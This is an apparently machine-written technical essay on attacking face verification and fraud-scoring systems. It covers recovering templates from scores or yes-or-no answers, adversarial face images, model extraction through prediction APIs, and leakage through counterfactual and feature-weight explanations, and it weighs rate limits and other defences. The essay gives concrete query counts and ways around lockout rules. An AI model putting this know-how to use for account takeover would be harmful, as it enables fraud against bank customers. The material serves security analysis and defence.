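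The forged pictures barely resemble the victims to a human eye, even when AWS scores them above 99. They are useful to an attacker who only needs the system to accept an image, but an employee who looked at the picture would probably become suspicious.

### Setting the budgets beside real limits

Temoshok and colleagues' rules for US government services disable a face login after at most 100 consecutive failures. The attack's 100 artificial faces resemble nobody in particular, so a verifier would reject nearly all of them and disable the login just as the attacker was ready to submit the forged face. But the attacker may need fewer than 100 queries. Against AWS, success approached 100% after 60 queries at thresholds of 80 and 90, and at 99 it began to climb steeply after about 50. A failure count shared by the attacker and the account holder would also reset to zero if the account holder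 logged in halfway through.

Other limits would still allow the attack, which takes 100 queries. The FIDO Alliance's compulsory limit permits 170 attempts in the first week. A budget of 200 attempts from unfamiliar devices might last an honest customer ten years, but it would also be enough to run the attack twice. Under a limit of five queries a day, the attack takes 20 days.

Most of those limits apply to login pages. Scores mostly pass between a company's servers and the comparison service, where limits have to be far looser because a bank needs about 30,000 comparisons to check its vendor's FMR. At a tenth of a cent per comparison, an attacker would pay ten cents for 100 scores about one victim, plus a one-time cost of about five dollars for the 4,950 preparatory comparisons.

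Only a limit on queries per target has much chance of detecting the attack, and it would have to be very strict. A lifetime cap of 50 scores per person might defeat the published attack at a threshold of 99, but it would also lock out daily users within two months. The cost premise is therefore false for any limit an operator could accept, if the verifier returns precise scores to someone who can choose the pictures. The same is true for an attacker who wants the whole template, because that takes 512 scores, fewer than two years of daily logins would produce.

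### Stricter thresholds, coarser scores or none

If limits can't do the job, the operator can change what each answer is worth.

Raising the threshold is the easiest change, and it increases the attacker's work. By the formula, going from an FMR of 1 in 100,000 to one in a million raises the number of scores needed from 49 to 151. But the formula never gives more than 512, however strict the threshold, and long before that point the verifier rejects many genuine customers. On the AgeDB photographs, one open-source model set to one in a million accepted only 59% of genuine pairs. It accepted 93% of the forgeries by Kim and colleagues. The comparison favours the forgeries, because they target the enrolled photograph, while the photographs in a genuine pair may be years apart. But a customer with an old passport photograph has the same gap between photographs.

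The strictest threshold is also oddly high. Each tenfold reduction in FMR raises the threshold by about 0.06, except the last, which raises it by 0.23. Only about eight of the 8.4 million pairs in each draw score above the strictest threshold, so a few people who appear in the photograph collection under two names could explain the jump. If so, the true threshold is lower and the attack would succeed more often than the paper reports.

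**Coarser scores** help less than one might expect, because errors in perpendicular directions don't add up to much. Suppose a service rounds every cosine to one decimal place, and 100 exact scores would give an attacker a template with a cosine of 0.64 to the real one. If the scores follow a bell curve, rounding reduces that to about 0.58, still above a threshold of 0.54. In the encrypted systems tested in *Template recovery attack on encrypted face recognition systems with unprotected decision*, rounding had a visible effect only at the strictest setting, an FMR of 1 in 100,000. There it cut the attack's success rate with 400 scores from 100% to just under 70%, but with 4,000 scores the rate was back above 91%.

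Rounding works better on some scales than on others. Commercial services return a confidence from 0 to 100. On the curve that Kim and colleagues use to convert AWS's confidence into a cosine, two perpendicular templates get a confidence of about 0.2, so rounding to whole numbers would turn most of the artificial faces' scores into 0. The attacker would still learn from the remaining scores, so this too would make the attack harder without ruling it out.

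Changing the model is more promising. The attack depends on the target arranging faces as the surrogate does, and Kim and colleagues tested two kinds of model that make the attack harder. One spreads templates more evenly, so that no 100 directions capture as much. It reduced the success rate at one in a million to 41%, about half the rate for comparable models. The other follows a suggestion in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* and distorts the geometry relative to open-source models, which reduced the success rate to 0.13%.

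The 0.13% figure is the best result of any defence here, but it was measured against attackers who kept their old surrogate instead of adapting. Someone who can buy scores for his own pictures may not need a surrogate. Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, show that a table of scores between known pictures is enough to work out a service's own templates, up to an unknown rotation that leaves all the angles intact. An attacker could perhaps use those templates to learn the unusual geometry directly, but nobody has tried this yet.

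**Returning no scores** removes the equations. *Template recovery attack on encrypted face recognition systems with unprotected decision* recommends that the operator of an encrypted system compare the score with the threshold before decrypting anything. As a partial measure, a commercial service could return a score only when it exceeds a high minimum that the caller can't lower. Each of the 100 artificial faces would then get a refusal with no score. But developers would lose the low scores they use to choose a threshold, and investigators would lose their lists of weaker candidates. A vendor would probably have to offer full scores to some customers on a separate key.

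Insiders can still see scores that are hidden from the public. Paik and Hwang also found that even when a bank hides its scores, the company that supplies its face comparison may sell scores to anyone with a credit card, and the supplier's name is often public. An attacker can't buy scores for the bank's customers because he doesn't have their enrolled faces, but he can use the scores he buys to learn which faces resemble unusually many people.

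Using a set of such faces and seeing only yes or no, Paik and Hwang got into accounts within 30 attempts up to 9.5 times as often as the FMR predicts. They spent at most $100 on the service. The risk to any one customer is still small. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the chance that one of thirty ordinary strangers gets in is 0.03%, and 9.5 times that is less than 0.3%. Across a million accounts that require only a face, that rate would mean nearly 3,000 break-ins instead of the 300 the operator expected.

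## What yes-or-no answers reveal

An operator who hides every score limits the attacker to at most one bit of information per query. Most yes-or-no answers reveal far less than that, but the attacker can choose queries whose answers reveal nearly a full bit. Whether extraction takes too many queries to be practical depends on that choice.

### How much one answer tells

An answer is informative to the extent that the attacker couldn't predict it. If he expects an acceptance with probability p, the answer gives him on average

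H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. For a stranger's face at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, this is about 0.0015 bits. He was almost certain of a refusal, and when it comes, it rules out only the one face in 10,000 that resembles the one he submitted. An acceptance would be worth 13.3 bits, but he needs about 10,000 attempts on average to get one.

A verifier reports only whether a particular face resembles the enrolled one, and the answer is nearly always no. Thirteen or fourteen bits would be plenty if an attacker could instead ask which half of all faces contains the enrolled one.

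After the first acceptance, the attacker can submit inputs that lie between an accepted one and a refused one. If he has no idea which side of the decision boundary an input falls on, p is ½ and the answer gives him a full bit.

A similarity score given to six decimal places can take about a million values, or roughly 20 bits. Since a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, hiding the score should mean that extracting a template takes about 20 times as many queries, plus those needed to get a first acceptance. The published attack needs close to that number.

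### Finding the centre of a sphere

Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman describe the attack in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*. Their verifier accepts every template within a fixed distance of the enrolled one. The accepted templates fill a 512-dimensional sphere centred on the enrolled template, so anyone who finds the centre has the template.

The attacker first submits strangers' templates until the verifier accepts one. He then moves from that template in a random direction by twice the sphere's radius, which always takes him outside the sphere because no two points in it are further apart. Each answer after that lets him halve the interval between the accepted and the refused template (*bisection*), and 20 answers locate a point on the surface to within about a millionth of the radius. He repeats this in other directions until he has enough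 surface points to calculate the centre.

In two dimensions, three surface points are enough to locate the template. Suppose the enrolled template is (1, 2) and the radius is 1. The attacker has found that the verifier accepts (1.2, 2) and refuses (3.2, 2), two units to the right. He then tests midpoints, halving the interval each time. The verifier refuses the point with first coordinate 2.2, accepts 1.7 and 1.95, and refuses 2.075, so the tests are converging on the surface point (2, 2). Searching in two more directions gives him (1, 3) and (0, 2).

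All three points are equally far from the unknown centre (a, b), so

(2 − a)² + (2 − b)² = (1 − a)² + (3 − b)² = a² + (2 − b)²

Setting the first expression equal to the last gives 4 − 4a = 0, so a = 1. Setting the first two expressions equal, with a = 1, gives 1 + (2 − b)² = (3 − b)², so b = 2. The centre is (1, 2), the enrolled template.

The attacker also learns the threshold, which is the distance from the centre to any surface point. He needs only a rough estimate of it beforehand, to know how far to move. If his estimate is twice the true value, finding each surface point requires one more answer.

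In a later paper, Rahimi and colleagues extend the attack to verifiers that use cosine similarity. For these verifiers, the accepted templates form a cone around the enrolled one, and every point on the cone's boundary scores exactly the threshold. An attacker who finds a boundary point therefore knows its score without seeing it and can use the same linear equations as an attacker who does see scores.

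Both papers call this the first reconstruction from yes-or-no answers, which is true for templates made of 512 decimal numbers. But *Exploit the Leak* (Durbet, Thiry-Atighehchi and colleagues, 2023) describes an older method, by Pagnin and colleagues, for templates made of zeros and ones. Once a guessed template is exactly at the edge of acceptance, flipping one of its bits leads to an acceptance if the bit was wrong and a refusal if it was right. After a first acceptance, recovering a template of *n* bits takes at most *n* + 2*ε* answers, where *ε* is the number of wrong bits the verifier tolerates. This is close to one answer per bit, which is about the minimum possible with yes-or-no answers.

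Durbet and colleagues also consider a verifier that is meant to return only yes or no but accidentally leaks the distance, for instance through malware or its power consumption. If it leaks the distance for refusals too, the attacker can correct the template one position at a time without first having to get an input accepted.

### The cost and the result

The expected number of queries is

1/FMR + P(d + 1)

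where *d* is the number of dimensions and *P* the number of answers spent on each surface point. The first term pays for the search for an acceptance and the second for the bisections. With d = 512 and P = 20:

| FMR | Search | Bisections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,260 | 10,360 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,260 | 11,260 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,260 | 20,260 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 10,260 | 1,010,260 |

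A stricter threshold lengthens the search but does not affect the bisections, because the centre of a smaller sphere is just as easy to find. Cosine similarity takes 20 fewer queries in total, since 512 points are enough.

The researchers tested the attack on 300 people and two openly available face models, ArcFace and FaceNet, at the two loosest settings in the table. The average error of the recovered templates was below 0.0001. On the same scale, the verifier set at 1 in 1,000 accepted any template within about 1 of the enrolled one. For comparison, the researchers tried averaging all the strangers' templates that the verifier had accepted. With the same number of queries, this gave an error of at least 0.30, and more queries barely reduced it. Accepted strangers cluster on some sides of the enrolled template instead of surrounding it evenly, so their average lies away from it.

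They then turned the recovered templates into pictures. The table shows how many of these pictures a verifier accepted at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

| What the verifier held | Template from ArcFace | Template from FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same photograph, same model | 99% | 100% |
| Different photograph, same model | 77% | 95% |
| Same photograph, different model | 69% | 49% |
| Different photograph, different model | 55% | 34% |

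When the same researchers used scores, the figures in the bottom row were 57% and 35%. With the scores hidden, the attack needed about 22 times as many queries (11,260 instead of 513), but the resulting pictures were practically as good.

The follow-up by Rahimi and colleagues repeats the test with both ways of comparing templates and a second collection of photographs. Between 97.6% and 100% of the recovered templates came within 1% of the threshold, depending on the setting.

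Using an image generator trained on faces also reduces the number of queries the attack needs. Ordinary algebra needs 512 equations to find a template's 512 numbers because it doesn't use the fact that very few such lists could come from a face. The researchers steered the generator, step by step, towards a picture whose template satisfied the equations they already had. Because the generator draws only faces, they needed far fewer equations. The total fell from over 10,000 queries to about 2,000, which is enough to find at most a hundred surface points.

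The saving depends on the attacker having a working copy of the verifier's network, including its internal calculations, to steer the generator. The figure of 2,000 also depends on the experiment's loose thresholds, because the generator doesn't shorten the search. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, the search alone would still take about 10,000 attempts.

### Who could carry it out

Like the score-based version, this attack requires submitting templates directly to the comparison, so it suits an insider better than a stranger at a login page. It also needs thousands of answers, and in both papers nothing stops the attacker from collecting them.

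The insider in these papers is a company that turns customers' pictures into templates but holds the enrolled templates only in encrypted form, without the key. The encryption is meant to keep the company from learning the templates, but the company can still learn them if it can submit thousands of queries and see the decisions.

The attack does the most harm to people whose faces the attacker can't find elsewhere. Someone who already has a good photograph of the account holder would gain little by reconstructing her face from 11,260 answers. The attack might do more harm with irises, which are hard to photograph, but the researchers tested only faces and left other traits to future work.

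Neither paper tests whether submitting pictures would work as well as submitting templates. An attacker with the network could compute the template of each picture he sends, so the attack may not require submitting templates directly.

### NIST's limits in the two phases

The rules that Temoshok and colleagues set for US government services work well against the search and hardly at all against the bisections.

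During the search, almost every answer is a refusal, and the verifier disables face login after at most 100 consecutive failures. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, an attacker who tries strangers' faces gets a first acceptance before reaching that limit on about 1% of accounts. At the experiment's FMR of 1 in 1,000, the attacker would succeed on nearly 10% of accounts, and at 1 in 100, on most of them.

An attacker can do better than with ordinary faces by using those that Paik, Hwang and colleagues built to resemble unusually many people. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, at least one of 30 such faces got into up to 2.2% of accounts on an open-source model and about 1% on AWS's comparison service, compared with roughly 0.3% for ordinary faces. An attacker who wants one particular customer's template will still probably fail, but one who would accept any customer's template could expect around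 ten first acceptances per thousand accounts on the AWS-based system without reaching the lockout.

Once the attacker has an acceptance, the limit on consecutive failures no longer matters much. About half of the answers in a bisection are acceptances, and each one resets the count. He would reach 100 consecutive refusals only if he went through five whole bisections without an acceptance. If the answers were as random as coin tosses, only about ten of the 10,260 would follow ten straight failures and trigger the 30-second delay, adding five minutes to the attack. The true delay would be somewhat longer because the first answers of each bisection are more likely to be refusals, but the rule doesn't limit the total number of queries.

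The same guidelines also require a physical authenticator, which protects customers better if the verifier checks it before the face. Checking both factors and returning a single verdict also works, because an attacker without the customer's phone is then refused whatever face he submits. The gap in the failure count therefore matters most for services that copy NIST's limits but ask only for a face, and for insiders who can reach the comparison without going through the login page.

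### What does cap the bisections

A total budget for each enrolled person closes the gap, as long as accepted attempts count toward it. The budget of 200 attempts from unfamiliar devices might last an honest customer ten years. Even if the attacker's first query succeeded, the remaining 199 would let him find fewer than ten surface points, and he needs 513, or perhaps a hundred with the face generator.

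Spreading the queries over many customers doesn't help an attacker find a template either. Each customer's template is the centre of a different sphere, and nine points on each of sixty spheres aren't enough to locate any of the centres. The attacker could still learn a threshold that all the customers share. A rate limit can therefore protect an enrolled template when the verifier returns only yes or no. The most efficient published attack needs about 2,000 answers, and a limit of about 200 is tolerable if the customer's own phone is exempt.

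The system has to keep the count where the attacker can't change it. In the encrypted systems that these papers study, this gives a second reason to prefer a total query budget over a limit on consecutive failures. The server that compares the templates can always count queries, but it can't read the encrypted decisions it returns, so it can't count consecutive failures unless another component reports them.

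Sensor authentication helps in another way, by taking away the attacker's freedom to submit whatever numbers he likes.

Rahimi and colleagues also suggest adding noise, either by making the threshold slightly uncertain or by randomly changing some decisions. A bisection that gets one wrong answer continues in the wrong half and ends up at the wrong point. Solving the equations magnifies small errors in the points, so even a little noise should spoil a precise reconstruction. However, if the verifier draws new noise for every query, the attacker can repeat a query and take the majority answer. Reducing the effect of the noise tenfold takes about a hundred repetitions. Noise is therefore a useful addition to a query budget, because it raises the number of answers the attacker needs, but a poor replacement for one. It would also make some honest customers who score close to the threshold pass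 one day and fail the next with the same quality of picture.

### Attacks that have to submit pictures

A larger body of research assumes that the attacker can upload pictures and sees only the decision. In these *decision-based* attacks, the attacker usually starts with a picture that the verifier accepts, such as a photograph of the victim, and wants one that looks like somebody else but still passes as the victim. This is useful when both a person and a machine check the picture, as with the portrait on an identity card.

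*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) was an early paper to apply the idea to faces. The method starts from the victim's photograph and gradually moves it towards the other person's, keeping a change only if it brings the picture closer and the verifier still accepts the result.

A picture can change in so many directions that a random change almost never brings it closer to a given goal. Dong and colleagues used pictures of 112 × 112 pixels with three colour values each, or 37,632 numbers, and they prove that blind random steps would need on the order of 37,632² attempts for one improvement. They therefore add a small push towards the goal at every step. They also make the changes on a coarser grid and concentrate on the parts of the picture where earlier changes succeeded.

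The table compares the paper's method with the older boundary attack, which moves randomly along the decision boundary. It shows the typical remaining difference per colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, between the accepted picture and the other person's real photograph. These figures are calculated from the average squared errors for attacks on ArcFace.

| Queries | Boundary attack | Dong and colleagues |
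|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 24 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

In their examples, people could no longer see the difference after about 2,000 queries. A commercial comparison service was harder to fool. The typical change was still about 13 across ten pairs of photographs, with up to 10,000 queries per pair. The service returned scores, which the researchers converted to yes or no using their own threshold.

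Later methods mostly try to save queries. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) attacks general image classifiers that return only a label. With budgets between 500 and 5,000 queries, it succeeded more often than five earlier methods at every budget tested. Much of the gain comes from choosing a better initial direction in which to change the image. On a large collection of everyday photographs, a direction derived from an unrelated picture reached the intended label 0.5% of the time, while one derived from a picture that already had that label reached it 10% of the time. The paper did not test face verifiers, which compare two pictures instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so the numbers may not carry over. A well-chosen starting picture would probably still help, and for a face that picture is a photograph of the victim.

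Even so, decision-based attacks often need tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). The method of Dong and colleagues still made fairly large changes at 1,000 queries, and a budget of 200 queries per person would stop it long before that point.

NIST's failure count would hinder this attack much less, because the attacker begins with an accepted photograph and doesn't have to search for one. Dong and colleagues adjust their steps so that about one attempt in five succeeds. At that rate, the chance that any given attempt begins a run of 100 refusals is about one in five billion. The 30-second delays would slow the attack more than they slow a bisection, adding roughly nine hours to 10,000 queries.

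Requiring images to come from a genuine camera hinders these attacks more than any delay. The attacker would have to photograph a print or a screen, and a change of two or three steps out of 255 in a pixel's value easily disappears in the noise and lighting of the new photograph.

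## Copying the decision rule and learning its factors

Limiting queries about one customer can protect her template when the verifier answers only yes or no. The limit does little against an attacker who wants the decision rule, because he can study it through his own accounts. Copying a plain face comparison model may not be worth the effort, since he can download a similar network. A fraud model is more useful to him, because he can learn from its decision factors what to fake. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* describes finance as particularly exposed and cites work in which attackers rebuilt risk models through systematic queries.

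### Solving a fraud score with two factors

Suppose a fraud model considers two factors, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how unfamiliar the device is, and how old the account is. It multiplies each factor by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability of fraud. This is a *logistic* model. Anyone who sees the probability *p* can undo the conversion by taking the *log-odds*, which gives back the plain sum:

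ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

An attacker submits three inputs.

| Device unfamiliarity | Account age | Probability of fraud | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.8% | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 81.8% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 18.2% | −1.5 |

With both factors at zero, the log-odds equal the constant *b*, so *b* is −0.5. An unfamiliar device raises the log-odds from −0.5 to 1.5, so its weight is 2. An old account lowers them from −0.5 to −1.5, so its weight is −1. The attacker now has the whole model and can calculate the result for a case he never queried. An unfamiliar device on an old account gives log-odds of 0.5, or a 62% probability of fraud.

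With *d* factors there are *d* weights and one constant, so *d* + 1 answers are enough, provided that no input is a combination of the others. A model with 100 factors takes 101 answers, and the attacker can choose all the inputs in advance. The attacker must be able to see the probability and set every factor. A business customer that sends the signals to a fraud-scoring vendor and gets a score back may be able to do both, while a stranger at a login page can do neither.

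Now suppose the model returns only a label, refusing whenever the probability exceeds 50% (log-odds above zero). It accepts both attempts from a familiar device and refuses both from an unfamiliar one, regardless of account age. These four answers make account age seem irrelevant.

To find the effect of account age, the attacker has to search between the extremes of device unfamiliarity. The answer changes at an unfamiliarity of 0.25 for a new account and 0.75 for an old one. These two points determine the line between acceptance and refusal, which shows him that the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. Locating each point to within a thousandth takes about ten answers, so he needs twenty instead of three. He still can't learn the scale of the weights, because a model with weights of 4 and −2 and a constant of −1 refuses exactly the same attempts but has different probabilities.

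### The demonstration of 2016

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, trained models on public data in their own accounts on two commercial services of the time, then rebuilt the models from the answers to their queries. Each copy matched the original on every input they tested.

| Service | Kind of model | Training data | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
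| Amazon | Logistic | Handwritten digits | 650 |
| Amazon | Logistic | Census records | 1,485 |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit applications | 1,150 |
| BigML | Decision tree | A survey about steak | 4,013 |

Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per prediction, so its two models cost 7 and 15 cents to copy.

A *decision tree* applies a series of tests to the input and ends at one of many "leaves", each with its own answer. Solving equations can't recover the tree, because its output jumps from leaf to leaf instead of changing smoothly. But most leaves returned a distinctive confidence value, which identified the leaf an input had reached. The researchers recovered the tests by varying one factor at a time and repeatedly halving the interval until they found where the confidence value changed.

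They also measured what happens when a service hides its scores. These are average query counts for models they trained themselves:

| Kind of model | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, two outcomes | 41 for a practically exact copy | 827 for over 99% agreement |
| Logistic, several outcomes | 260 for a practically exact copy | 26,000 for over 99.9% agreement |
| Small neural network | 5,410 for over 99.9% agreement | 108,200 for 99.2% agreement |

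Hiding the scores multiplied the attacker's work by 20 to 100. Rounding them helped much less. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to attacks on logistic models with several outcomes. Rounding to two or three places weakened those attacks, but they still worked far better than attacks that used only labels.

In one experiment, the model named which of 40 people a picture showed. An earlier attack had needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct a recognisable face of one of them, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model, using 41,216 queries, and then reconstructed all 40 faces on their own computer. A modern verifier compares templates instead of choosing from a list of names, so these numbers don't carry over, but an attacker who has copied one still needs no more queries for each further victim.

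### Copying from labels alone

Later research on models that return only labels has studied two kinds of attack. Attackers need very few queries to train a surrogate model that gives similar answers, but billions to recover the original model's weights.

Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of training surrogates of its language model. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, trained a surrogate with only 100 labels. A graph neural network classifies things partly by their links to other things, which would suit a fraud model that has to detect forty accounts sharing one phone.

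They divided the copy into an *encoder*, which turns each item into a list of numbers, and a small *head*, which turns those numbers into a label. The encoder required no queries. For networks that must classify new items, the researchers left it untrained, because random weights were enough to place similar items close together. They sorted their own unlabelled data into 100 clusters, queried the target on the most central item in each, and trained the head on the answers.

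On a network of physicists sorted by research field, the copy was right 91.2% of the time and the original 96.0%, and the two agreed on 92.7% of items. An earlier method took about 5,000 queries to reach similar accuracy and needed the target's internal numbers as well as its labels. Agreement was lower on four other data sets, between 74% and 90%.

The attack assumes that the attacker has plenty of data of the same kind as the target's training data. Such data is easy to get for photographs but hard to get for a bank's login records. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) considers a similar shortage and limits the attacker to 5,000 labels. It notes that existing methods for everyday photographs take thousands or even millions of queries, which is impractical where suitable pictures are scarce.

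Recovering the weights themselves takes much more work. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), researchers had been trying to extract weights for three decades, and a breakthrough in 2020 still relied on the network's raw numerical outputs. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) extracted the weights of trained networks with several layers using only labels.

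Their attack exploits the shape of the decision boundary. In the networks they studied, each neuron is either on or off, and the boundary is flat except where it bends because a neuron switches. The attacker finds many bends, works out which ones belong to the same neuron, and uses them to calculate that neuron's weights. This calculation leaves open which side of a bend has the neuron switched on. The researchers determine this by comparing the angles of the boundary on the two sides of each bend, which takes no further queries.

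One attack that copies neural networks by querying them recovered every neuron that was more than rarely active, and the copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random inputs. But the networks had only four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the attack took about 5.3 billion queries for the smaller ones and 106 billion for the larger. At a tenth of a cent per query, copying one of the smaller networks would cost $5.3 million. The attacker must also know the network's layout and be able to submit any numbers as input.

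It is also uncertain whether the method will scale. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that some weights become exponentially harder to observe as networks get deeper, and proposed a way around this that uses later layers. *Normal Alignment* (2026) improved the step that determines each neuron's direction. Finding the bends still takes the most queries, roughly a quarter of a million per bend in the experiments by Ito and colleagues.

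The assumption that copying a model takes many queries holds for exact copies of deep networks that return only labels. For a surrogate, the number of queries depends on how good a copy the attacker needs, and a hundred answers can be enough to make a useful one.

### Agreement is not the same as knowing the factors

Overall agreement with a fraud model can overstate how well a surrogate copies it. If the model refuses only 1% of attempts, a surrogate that accepts everybody agrees with it 99% of the time. Agreement means little for fraud unless it is measured among the refusals or close to the decision boundary.

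A surrogate can also agree closely with the real model while relying on the wrong factors. Suppose the real model reacts only to unfamiliar devices, but unfamiliar devices and foreign locations always appeared together in the attacker's data. A surrogate that reacts only to foreign locations would agree with the model on all of those attempts. A fraudster who trusted it would fake a local address, but the login would still fail because it came from a new phone.

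*SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, makes the same point about decision trees, where a copy can agree with the original on ordinary data yet lack whole branches that such data never reach. It recommends also testing copies on inputs drawn evenly from the full range of possible values. Tramèr and colleagues ran both kinds of test. They copied a small neural network using 1,112 answers with scores, and the copy agreed with the original on 98.2% of ordinary inputs but 94.3% of evenly drawn ones.

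An impostor plans to submit unusual input, so he wants to know which factors affect the decision, though he doesn't need all of them. Reliably learning that the bank skips its extra check on devices older than a month, for example, may help him more than a surrogate model that closely matches the bank's decisions but relies on the wrong factors.

### Altering the answers

Besides using puzzles or other requirements to make each answer harder to get, an operator can change some of the answers so that they are less useful to learn from. The crudest method is to flip labels at random. Podhajski and colleagues tested this with a target that gave a wrong label 10% of the time and an attacker who again had 100 queries.

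| Data | Copy's accuracy, honest answers | Copy's accuracy, 10% flipped | Agreement, honest answers | Agreement, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists | 91.2% | 90.0% | 92.7% | 84.1% |
| Computer scientists | 78.4% | 77.9% | 79.2% | 71.5% |
| Photography products in an online shop | 86.8% | 82.5% | 89.8% | 78.0% |
| Reddit posts | 82.5% | 79.1% | 82.7% | 71.2% |
| Wikipedia articles | 65.5% | 62.7% | 73.6% | 73.4% |

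The copies lost between 0.5 and 4.3 points of accuracy. Training largely averages out random errors because they have no consistent direction. Agreement seems to have fallen more, though this may be an artifact of how it was measured. If the test compared the copy with the altered answers, one in ten of which was wrong, a copy that agreed with the true model 93% of the time would match only about 84% of those answers. Four of the five rows fit that explanation.

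Honest users get a wrong answer one time in ten. That error rate is unacceptable for a verifier, because it would let in one stranger in ten, a thousand times the false match rate (FMR) that NIST permits. An operator could change only acceptances into refusals, but changing 10% of them would raise a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 5% to 14.5%.

In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) choose their alterations more carefully. They replace the original model with three networks of different designs and average the outputs. They train each network against a simulated copier, rewarding the network for agreeing with the original model on ordinary pictures and for being hard to imitate on distorted ones. The table gives the accuracy of an attacker's copy on two standard collections of small photographs.

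| Pictures | What the service returns | Copy without the defence | Copy with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 categories | Scores | 87% | 41% |
| 10 categories | Labels | 85% | 71% |
| 100 categories | Scores | 59% | 15% |
| 100 categories | Labels | 73% | 56% |

Honest users lost nothing. On the ten categories, the defended service was right 95.5% of the time, slightly more than the original.

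The defence works much better when the service returns scores, because it can distort the probabilities of nine unlikely categories without changing which category comes first. Honest users still get the same top answer, while the copier trains on false probabilities. If the service returns only a label, any distortion changes the answer itself, so an operator who has already stopped returning scores has little to gain from altering answers. The attackers in these tests generated their own pictures and sent millions of them. Cheng and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

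### Attacks that need no answers

The argument for limiting queries also assumes that the attacker needs the model's answers. But he can prepare an attack on his own model instead, and this *transferred attack* works if the real model makes the same mistake.

A surrogate model doesn't have to match its target very closely to help an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues describe work by Papernot and others, who trained surrogates that agreed with their targets only about 80% of the time. Inputs that fooled the surrogate still fooled the target with high probability. An attacker who wants to get something accepted may not need the extra queries required for a closer copy.

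An attacker may not need to train a surrogate for a face recognition model, because independently trained face models represent faces in much the same way. They can download an open model and use it to prepare a picture without querying the target. The first query the operator sees is then the attack itself, and a rate limit can't block it, because any limit that lets honest customers log in must allow a first attempt. Such an attack is less reliable than one tuned to the target, and it still has to get past the camera and the check for masks.

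Any fraudster can guess that a fraud model treats a new device as suspicious, but not how much weight it gives each factor or where the bank sets its threshold. To learn those, he has to query the model, unless the details leak or someone tells him.

### What explanations give away

Operators sometimes explain their service's decisions to customers, developers or a regulator, and two common kinds of explanation reveal the decision rule in different ways.

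A *counterfactual* tells the refused person what would have changed the result, such as "you would have passed if…". Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that a single counterfactual can reveal the entire decision boundary of a linear model, a class that includes logistic models.

In the two-factor example, the model refuses an attempt from an unfamiliar device on a new account, which is the point (1, 0). The service finds the nearest point that would pass, measuring distance in a straight line, and reports (0.4, 0.3). The suggested change is −0.6 in device unfamiliarity and +0.3 in account age. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so these two numbers are in the same ratio as the weights, 2 to −1, with the signs reversed. Since (0.4, 0.3) lies on the boundary, the attacker can now work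 out where the boundary runs from one answer, which took twenty answers when the service returned only labels.

The service leaks less if it measures distance by adding up the changes. The smallest change is then to the device alone, and the service returns (0.25, 0). The attacker gets one point on the boundary and learns that the device counts for more than the account's age, but not by how much. Otto and colleagues prove that, with this distance measure, the attacker needs at most *d* + 1 counterfactuals, or 101 for a model with 100 factors. If the service also builds in a safety margin, so that a customer who follows the advice approximately will still pass, the attacker needs up to 101 ordinary answers as well. Advice to change one thing is also easier for a customer to follow than advice to change everything a little.

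All this assumes an exact counterfactual and a linear model. The second assumption often holds at banks, which use linear models so that they can explain them. For decision trees, *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes an attack that rebuilds the tree perfectly with orders of magnitude fewer queries than the 2016 method. The attack needs a service that returns the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker specifies, and few real services do.

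The other common kind of explanation, *feature weights*, states how much each factor contributed to a decision. SHAP, a widely used method, compares each factor with its average. For a logistic model with independent factors, each factor's contribution to the log-odds is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose the average customer has a device unfamiliarity of 0.2 and an account age of 0.5. The refused attempt gets the explanation "device +1.6, account age +0.5". An attempt from a familiar device on an old account gets "device −0.4, account age −0.5". The device's contribution changed by 2 when its value changed by 1, so its weight is 2. The same calculation gives a weight of −1 for account age. Two such explanations reveal every weight, however many factors the model has.

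*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and reports that explanations reduced the number of queries needed to copy a model. A more recent experiment suggests that part of this reduction had another cause. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the separate components of a published attack that uses explanations to choose which input to try next. They tested it on six data sets and five kinds of model.

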